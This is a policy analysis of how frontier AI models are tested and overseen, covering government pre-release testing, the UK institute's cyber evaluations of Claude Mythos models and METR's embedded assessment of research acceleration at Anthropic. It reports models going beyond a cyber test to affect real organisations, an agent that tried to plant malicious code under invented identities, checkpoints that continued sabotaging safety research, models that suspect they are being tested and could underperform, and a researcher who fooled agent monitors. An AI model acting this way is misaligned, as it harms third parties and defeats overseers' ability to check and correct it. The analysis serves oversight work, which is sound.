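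Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, often by burdening their smaller rivals. The suspicion is reasonable when the head of a leading laboratory proposes the industry's rules. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over far more revenue, and it may have more influence over which tests become the standard.

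However, checking seems to cost too little to keep rivals out. Twenty inspectors at an assumed $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year. Split equally among ten developers, that is $600,000 each, or 0.12% of revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold in the state laws. New York already plans to charge large developers for its costs. Smaller companies would pay nothing unless Congress set a lower threshold. A mandatory wait would cost far more, but mostly for companies with a much stronger model to use, which would often include Anthropic. Sacks's accusation is more persuasive when applied to control of the process. If developers choose their own evaluators or write the tests, the law could give them an official endorsement with little scrutiny.

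Companies also object that they could lose secrets. Goyal and colleagues note that access to a model can expose trade secrets and personal data, and that outsiders can extract training data or distil a copy of the model even through an ordinary programming interface. An inspector who can read internal logs could learn which research methods work, and rivals would pay a lot for that information. Legislators can limit the number of inspectors, make them work on the company's machines and punish leaks. They can't remove the risk entirely, because inspectors probably need to see valuable information to check the claims that matter.

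## Government tests of models before release

Two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), test models before companies release them. No law in either country requires companies to take part, so the institutes depend on agreements with developers. When a developer cooperates, the testers choose their own tasks and often test the model without the safeguards that ordinary customers face. If a developer refuses, the testers have to wait until the model is released.

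### The American agreements

The Biden administration set up CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. CAISI signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

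Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Otherwise, a model that refuses to write attack code would get a low score even if it could write the code well. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and let experts from other agencies take part, who may know about weapons or attack methods that a company's own testers do not.

The agreements aren't contracts, and companies can withdraw at any time, as the news site The Next Web reported in May. CAISI can't demand a model or delay a release, so the company decides which model to submit and when. NIST's announcement sets no minimum time for testing and no rule on what CAISI may publish. It doesn't name the unreleased models or give any results, so the public knows only that the tests took place.

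In June 2026 President Trump's Executive Order 14409 added a second voluntary arrangement, for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency helps to set a classified threshold and decides which models meet it. The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before the model first goes to "trusted partners", selected organisations that get it early. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered three could say it had cooperated. The Federation objects that the same official sets and applies the standard, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that independent, government-funded research centres assess the models.

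The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the testing framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the starting date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished in September. The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but fewer to hide how long testers get or what happens when a company refuses.

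Outsiders who can't see the tests have to trust the testers, and politics has made that harder. The Next Web reports that the White House pushed out one CAISI director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that month that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither report shows that anyone changed a test result.

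### A British test of Claude Mythos Preview

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was founded in November 2023 and describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI publishes some of its results in detail, so readers can follow its test of Claude Mythos Preview and compare its account with Anthropic's.

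Anthropic gave outside testers an early snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview before announcing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) doesn't name those who tested the model's cyber skills, but its description closely matches AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI started with capture-the-flag challenges, where a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

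These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack joins many steps together. The institute had therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. It gave Mythos Preview ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The model completed 22 steps on average and took over the whole network in three attempts, becoming the first model to do so. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system.

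The two accounts agree on the main results, but Anthropic's is less precise. Anthropic reports that the model solved the network simulation but doesn't give the number of attempts, and it puts the expert's time at "over 10 hours". They also interpret the failure on Cooling Tower differently. Anthropic treats it as a limit on how much the model had improved. AISI warns that it doesn't necessarily show the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office systems.

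Anthropic ran 35 tasks from Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and Mythos Preview solved all of them in every one of ten trials. A perfect score can't show how far a model's ability extends, but the institute's simulations were still hard enough to show this.

The simulations were also easier than a real attack because the networks had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but doesn't know whether it could attack well-defended ones. Anthropic's most striking claim was that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The simulations provide little evidence for that because, according to Anthropic, they feature known weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords.

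### Limited computing and time

Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and the institute expects it would have done better with more. At Anthropic's price of $25 per million input tokens, one attempt would cost roughly $2,500 if every token were an input token. A developer or a wealthy attacker could easily pay for ten times as many tokens. The test also included only ten attempts, and three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

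Testers also have limited time with a model before its release. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview AI research tasks, where each experiment takes hours or days however fast the model writes. Anthropic describes the model as "severely time constrained" in these tests and calls the results a lower bound. The company's own researchers had no such limit and could keep testing it on new tasks for months.

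Stronger elicitation can make a test dangerous. In an evaluation reported in August 2026, the institute gave Mythos 5 internet access, as a real attacker would have, and ran it without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that, in the wider set of tests, one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it. That person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

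AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work, having tightened internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran. The new limits are sensible, but a model that would have used the internet to solve a task may now score lower.

### The version that testers receive

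In May 2026 the institute tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of a real difference, since a model with a 30% success rate would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time. The newest models also did better with more computing. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* shows their progress on The Last Ones rising steeply beyond a million tokens.

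The two checkpoints had the same product name and were tested about a month apart. An official who read only the first result could have concluded that Mythos Preview was unable to complete Cooling Tower, even though Anthropic may already have had a version that could.

An early version can also make a model look worse behaved than the final one. Outside testers started two checkpoints of Mythos Preview partway through a task in which an AI agent had already begun to sabotage safety research, and recorded whether the model continued. The earlier checkpoint continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. Andon Labs tested an earlier version in a simulated business and found it unusually aggressive towards competitors. Anthropic expected the final version to do somewhat better and regretted being unable to provide it. Testers could catch many such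 differences by repeating a few tasks on the final model, but only if the developer leaves time.

### Models that suspect a test

Testers have also measured how often models suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the highest figure, from the British institute's pre-release testing of Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which examines how a model chooses to behave, for instance whether it breaks rules to finish a task. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the same figure.

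Other tests have produced much lower figures, partly because the testers counted different things.

| Model | What the testers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | The model mentioned a possible test, in outside tests of research sabotage | 12% |
| Mythos Preview | The model privately considered a possible test, in Anthropic's main behavioural tests | About 29% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Awareness of a test affected a choice the model made, in Anthropic's audit | 43% |
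| Mythos 5.2 | The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, in the UK test | 96% |

These rates don't form a trend, but Anthropic used the measure behind the 43% figure on several models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) lists 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5, so awareness seems to be rising. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the other results for awareness.

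A model may also be better at recognising tests than its writing suggests. Mythos Preview mentioned a possible test in only 12% of the outside testers' sabotage scenarios, but when the testers asked it to distinguish real usage from imitations, it was right 78% of the time.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports the 29% figure for Mythos Preview and concludes that test results alone are a weaker basis for policy than many current frameworks assume. This is a serious problem for tests of behaviour, so the model's outside testers warned against relying on their finding that it never started to sabotage research on its own.

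The 96% figure matters less for tests of ability. A capture-the-flag challenge is openly a set task, and this usually gives a model no reason to fail. If the model breaks into the system, it has shown that it can, whether or not it suspected a test. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it, so the figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 held back.

A low score is harder to interpret, because a model that can tell tests from ordinary work could deliberately do worse on tests if it had a tendency to. One check is to compare its scores with how well it does similar work inside the company. A large gap would need explaining, but government testers would need the company's internal records to find it.

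### Tests that come after internal use

Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before announcing the model. It first held a 24-hour internal review to check that the model was unlikely to damage the company's own systems, its first review of this kind. No outside tester had to approve the release to staff. Anthropic's later *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on reviews before internal deployment, so they are apparently now part of its process.

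A test scheduled around a release can come too late, because the model may already have had weeks of access to the company's code and computers, where it could have caused damage or helped to build its successor. If the company never releases the model, the test never comes due. The 30-day period in Trump's order has this problem even though it begins before general release, because the government counts it back from the first release to trusted partners. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that risks are now emerging earlier, during development.

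A law could instead require a test when a company first uses a model internally. The government would then have known about Mythos Preview by 24 February. The law would need to define first use carefully, since researchers run a model many times during training to check its progress. It might define first use as the day when staff outside the training team can first use the model for ordinary work.

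Testing at that point would have to be repeated, because an early checkpoint may be weaker than the final model. If five companies each put four new models a year into internal use, and the government tested each one twice, it would run 40 evaluations a year, compared with CAISI's average of about 24. A long test would also delay the company's research. A regulator could reduce both problems with a short test before wide internal use and a longer one while staff use the model under restrictions.

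A missed test would also be harder to notice, because officials might not know the model existed. To find out, they would need access to the company's records or someone inside the company, such as the assessors OpenAI agreed to admit in November 2026.

### Cooperation and legal power

The case for voluntary testing is that companies share more when they trust the testers. Ticong reports that Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given British and American government researchers models at several stages of development, versions the public never saw, and internal security information. The researchers used these to look for ways around the company's safeguards, and Anthropic changed the safeguards in response. A company under legal orders might hand over only what the law listed, and do so through its lawyers.

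Both institutes can also offer companies knowledge that the companies lack. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the institute's close work with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies. Anthropic can hire excellent security researchers, but hiring them doesn't give it access to a government's classified files. The British institute wants to keep this relationship with developers and says it is not seeking to impose requirements on them.

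In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, which showed the weakness of relying on cooperation. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern within the British government. The institute had paused its riskiest cyber tests at the time, which may have been part of the reason. However, Anthropic had let it test Mythos 5, which, like Mythos 5.1, was restricted to selected American organisations. After release, the institute could study the generally available Fable 5.1, which uses the same underlying model but has safeguards that block some of the most sensitive work.

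Anthropic later gave the institute a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, and it had submitted Mythos Preview knowing that the results would be alarming, so its record is better than the refusal alone suggests. But a government can't infer much from a missing test when the company is free to refuse for any reason. The Next Web points out that a company could find a dangerous ability in its own model, decline the government's test and release the model anyway. On this view, companies cooperate mainly to avoid legislation, and they have less reason to do so when legislation looks unlikely.

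Legal power alone would not give a government enough testers. The Next Web puts CAISI's staff at fewer than 200, compared with tens of thousands of researchers at AI companies. At an assumed $250,000 each, 200 people would cost $50 million a year, about a third of the estimated chip cost of one training run of 10^26 operations. Doubling the staff would be cheap by comparison, but skilled testers are scarce and the companies pay them more.

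The best arrangement is probably a short list of legal duties, supplemented by voluntary cooperation. A law could require companies to notify the government of each new model, provide the version that their staff use, with its safeguards removed, and allow a minimum number of days for testing. The EU's AI Office already has legal power to evaluate the models that the EU's law covers. Companies could still share more than the law requires, as Anthropic did with its security details.

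American companies have fair reason to worry about who would hold the power to test models before release. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. A testing agency that took instructions from the White House could similarly use delays to punish a company. Congress could limit this risk by setting the length of the tests in law, letting companies appeal to a court, and protecting the agency's director from dismissal without cause.

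## METR's assessment inside Anthropic, August to October 2026

Testers who spend a few weeks with a new model can learn what it does, but the evidence of how fast its developer's models are improving, and why, is in the company's records. In August 2026 Anthropic opened some of its records to the nonprofit METR. METR acted as an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with access to some or all of its internal systems. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

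Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the rate of progress as a warning sign. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

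### Records, interviews and no models

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, a little over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the effort equalled about two and a half people working full-time. Over eleven weeks, that is roughly half a year of one person's work, or about $160,000 at an assumed $300,000 per person per year.

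METR called the access unprecedented. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what the access covered, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company gave METR more than it had expected.

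METR did not use the unreleased models itself, and according to Brinsa it neither requested nor received access to them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says only that METR lacked unrestricted access. METR therefore analysed scores that Anthropic supplied for these models.

This leaves a possible source of error, especially in claims about pace. If Anthropic's staff had become better since 2024 at eliciting a model's best performance, the scores would have risen faster than the models improved. Outsiders can retest the older, released models to check for this, but they can't retest the unreleased ones. If METR had been able to run the model, it could have checked a score with a fairly small sample of questions. For a reported benchmark score of 70%, 100 questions drawn at random would show whether the true figure was within about nine percentage points of that.

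METR had used more direct methods at Anthropic before. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside the company testing the software that monitors its AI agents. Acting in place of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Testing the monitors directly gave METR evidence it could not have got from Anthropic's description of them.

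### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark is a poor measure of several years of progress. Early models may fail nearly every question, and later ones may answer nearly all of them correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed, combines many benchmarks by putting models and tests on the same scale. Each model has a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and the expected score is

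1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Analysts choose the values that best fit all the known scores. They can then compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests.

Anthropic has its own version of the index, called AECI. METR found that Anthropic's models rose on it 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

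The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa notes, it covers only the error in each model's score and not the choice of models to include. The result also depends on what analysts assume about task difficulty within each benchmark, because this determines how much a given rise in score counts. Suppose one model raises a score from 50% to 60% and a later one raises it from 90% to 95%. With the formula above, the second step is about 1.8 times as large as the first. If the curve followed a normal distribution instead, the second step would be about 1.4 times as large, and progress would appear to speed up less.

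METR tried several such alternatives and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. It said most of them fitted the data about equally well, so readers have little reason to treat 1.9 as much better than nearby estimates.

| METR's estimate | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
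| Overall judgement, using unpublished evidence as well | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The figure of 1.4 is a problem for the main estimate. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

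The baseline may also have been low. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was a fifth slower than normal, later progress was about 1.5 times the normal rate. This matters for the safety threshold because the policy compares current progress with the fastest rate the company previously sustained.

Benchmarks also measure improvement less well when scores are near the ceiling. In the formula, with *a* set to 1, one extra unit of capability can raise a score from 50% to 73%, but it adds only about one percentage point to a score of 98.2%. A few wrongly marked questions could hide a gain that small.

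The published evidence strongly suggests that progress on the index sped up, since every estimate is above 1, but it supports a doubling much less firmly. Most, but not all, of METR's team concluded that the pace had doubled after also considering evidence they could not publish. METR limited the finding to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. Some news coverage left out this limit. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Scripps News, opens by describing Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

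### What the internal models added

The biggest visible effect of METR's access was on the list of models. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's system card for a recent Haiku model gave an acceleration of about 1.7 times, and that adding newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. The internal models continue the faster trend, which makes a lasting change more plausible. With public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate.

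METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Release dates can misrepresent the pace of progress. Suppose two models reach staff in January and July, but the company releases them in February and October. The models are six months apart for staff and eight months apart for customers, so an outsider would underestimate the pace by a quarter. Release dates also omit any model that the company never releases. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August risk report disclosed a model, called Model 2, that the company had no plans to release.

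These dates also allow a rough estimate of how far employees' models are ahead of customers'. Anthropic's index had been rising by about 15.6 points a year when the company announced Mythos Preview. At 1.9 times that rate, it would rise by about 30 points a year. A six-week delay between internal use and release, as with Mythos Preview, would then put employees' models about 3.4 points ahead on average. A longer delay would increase the lead.

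### The share that METR credited to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, this implies that AI sped it up by a factor of 1.8 when its effect is added to those of other causes, or about 1.74 (2^0.8) when the effects are multiplied. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put AI's effect at a factor of 1.7.

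This share is much less certain than the rise in the index. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not hiring, which one Anthropic researcher named as probably the biggest factor. METR thought causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025 but had since become less important. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. METR had to estimate how fast the research would have gone without AI, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

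The interviews do suggest how AI might have this effect. In one that Brinsa recounts, a researcher said staff used to skip some experiments because coding an idea could take a day or two, and that with AI's help they tested many more. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon.

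### Why twelvefold productivity is a different measure

In October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. They answered informal Slack polls by choosing emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. People who enjoy using a model may also be more likely to answer.

Even if the answers were accurate, they would not show that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times as fast. Cotra explains why in three steps.

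1. Better training methods are only one source of progress, because larger training runs also improve models. Suppose larger runs supplied a third of the earlier progress and continue to grow at the same rate. Methods must then improve 2.5 times as fast for total progress to double, since 2.5 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 2. If larger runs supplied half, the figure is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration is uncertain.
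2. Researchers need computing for experiments as well as time. If the two matter equally and the computing stays the same, research speeds up only by the square root of the increase in labour. Methods that improve two to three times as fast therefore require four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace requires still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

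Cotra's tenfold estimate is close to the staff's twelvefold one, but this only weakly confirms either. If labour mattered twice as much as experimental computing, the second step would give only about three to five times as much labour. A regulator should therefore not infer the pace of research from a productivity survey without evidence of how much computing limits that research.

### The February survey and the August report

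METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's published reports with the evidence behind them. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer to one question as negative.

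The survey covered 20 people, so a single answer was 5% of the total. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that Anthropic had looked mainly for full automation, although AI could speed up research dangerously before it replaced the researchers.

METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR then prepared a second review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, and that METR did not review whether the company was right to leave it out.

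The August report raised a subtler problem. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software. Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

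The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, which was just below 2, but it was misleading about the uncertainty because a reader could reasonably have thought that the company was well below its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anyone with the legal power to obtain both versions could have made this comparison, which required no access to a model and far less technical work than METR's own estimate.

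### The statement to investors

Anthropic was also describing its pace of progress to investors, in amendments to its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. In an amendment of 2 November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for research sped up by AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a second amendment, on 10 November, that it had met the threshold. The company drew this conclusion from its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not from what it had seen its current models do.

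In a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 dated the day before, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's expected progress.

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought shares can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained a material falsehood or was misleading because it left out a material fact. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can also be liable unless they show that they took reasonable care, and deliberate falsehood is a crime. If a company sold $20 billion of shares and their value fell by 10% because of a false statement, investors could claim up to $2 billion, whereas the maximum penalty under California's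 reporting law is $1 million per violation.

Anthropic's statement is mostly about what it expects, which makes it harder to prove false. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can create liability if the company did not sincerely hold it, or if leaving out facts about its basis made it misleading. The usual protection for forward-looking statements does not cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic has good reason to keep records that support its forecast. METR saw forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic redacted the details.

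Securities law also protects investors, not the public. A company that understated a dangerous ability might face no shareholder lawsuit if its shares did not lose value. The SEC's staff can ask questions about a filing before it takes effect, but they review its disclosures to investors and do not test models. The filing therefore makes Anthropic's claim more credible but does not show outsiders whether it is correct.

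### What Anthropic removed, and why

For this assessment, Anthropic had a contractual right to redact anything from METR's published report that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not describe included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

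Despite the loss, readers can judge the index estimate reasonably well because METR published its alternatives, but they have much less basis for judging the 80% share. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't examine the analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

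Mowshowitz takes the redactions as a sign that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A reader who saw everything might be more or less confident in the doubling.

Anthropic said it aimed to redact confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged on X that this made METR's work harder to check. But if METR had published which methods produced the largest gains, rivals could have copied them, and the report might have sped up the race it was meant to monitor. The redactions also did not hide an alarming conclusion, which would have been the most obvious motive for abusing them.

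Comparison with an earlier METR report suggests that much of the difficulty came from the subject being assessed. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which METR published in May, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate without their developers' permission or control. METR stated that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A developer can often discuss how well it controls its agents without revealing how to train a better model, but it is much harder to provide evidence about the pace of its research without revealing the research.

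This argument is much weaker when the reader is a public body that could keep the information confidential. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information (White, 2026). White called the material highly commercially sensitive, accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and described this as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

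The letter does not explain why the committee could not read the report in private. The company had some reason to refuse, since members of Parliament might leak the report and would need technical advisers to understand it. But it could have offered to let one or two security-cleared experts read it at its London office. Commons committees can formally demand documents, but they can do little to enforce a demand, especially against a foreign company. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress could require the company to produce the evidence and have congressional experts examine it in private.

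### Anthropic's influence over the assessment

Anthropic decided which questions METR could pursue, but METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. The plan included a check of how Anthropic divided its computing between improving capabilities and safety work. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. This doesn't show that the figures were embarrassing, but the division of computing is one of the easier things for an inspector to check, and Anthropic has proposed letting embedded evaluators monitor it. In an inspection required by law, the company should not be able to withdraw a question after the work has begun.

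METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. This was a sensible precaution, though it is hard to measure whether the prospect of a job made the person a little more generous to Anthropic. The problem will recur, because the people best qualified to evaluate a frontier developer are often the people it wants to hire.

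METR took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Its reliance on companies for access is a bigger concern for its independence than the tokens, because it can't do this kind of work without their permission. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access, but it still criticised the redactions, which counts in its favour. A regulator with a legal right of entry could make such criticisms without risking its access.

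### Employee-like access and its costs

Anthropic changed its terms during the assessment. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said that evaluators should have expertise in frontier models, hold no shares in the company they assess, and not depend on it financially or operationally. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR's team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

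The redaction terms are narrower than those for the November report. According to Anthropic, as quoted by the Ukrainian news site Internetua, the company cannot veto publication but can require redactions in categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed. If the categories are as narrow as Anthropic suggests, a future assessment of pace could include more evidence. How much more depends largely on whether the categories also cover estimates of algorithmic progress, which were among the most important omissions in November.

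Anthropic compared the arrangement with the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. Unlike Anthropic, a bank can't end an examination or remove a question from it. Bank examiners' findings are confidential, but they go in full to the regulator, which can order the bank to change. US law also bars a bank's senior federal examiners from working for that bank for a year after they leave the government. METR informs the public, which bank examiners don't do, but it has no power to make Anthropic act or to show a government what Anthropic has redacted.

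Wider access also creates more places from which someone could steal secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May it saw attackers systematically probe its public systems and try, without success, to reach internal data through an endpoint it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information either time, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

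Keeping the evidence on Anthropic's laptops and systems reduces this danger, because an attacker who breaks into METR won't find it. But it also means that METR works on machines Anthropic controls, so the company could in principle see which files METR's evaluators open. A government inspectorate would also have to choose between working on the developer's machines and holding its own copies. To hold copies safely, it would need security good enough to resist the intelligence services and criminals who already target the developers.

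## OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors

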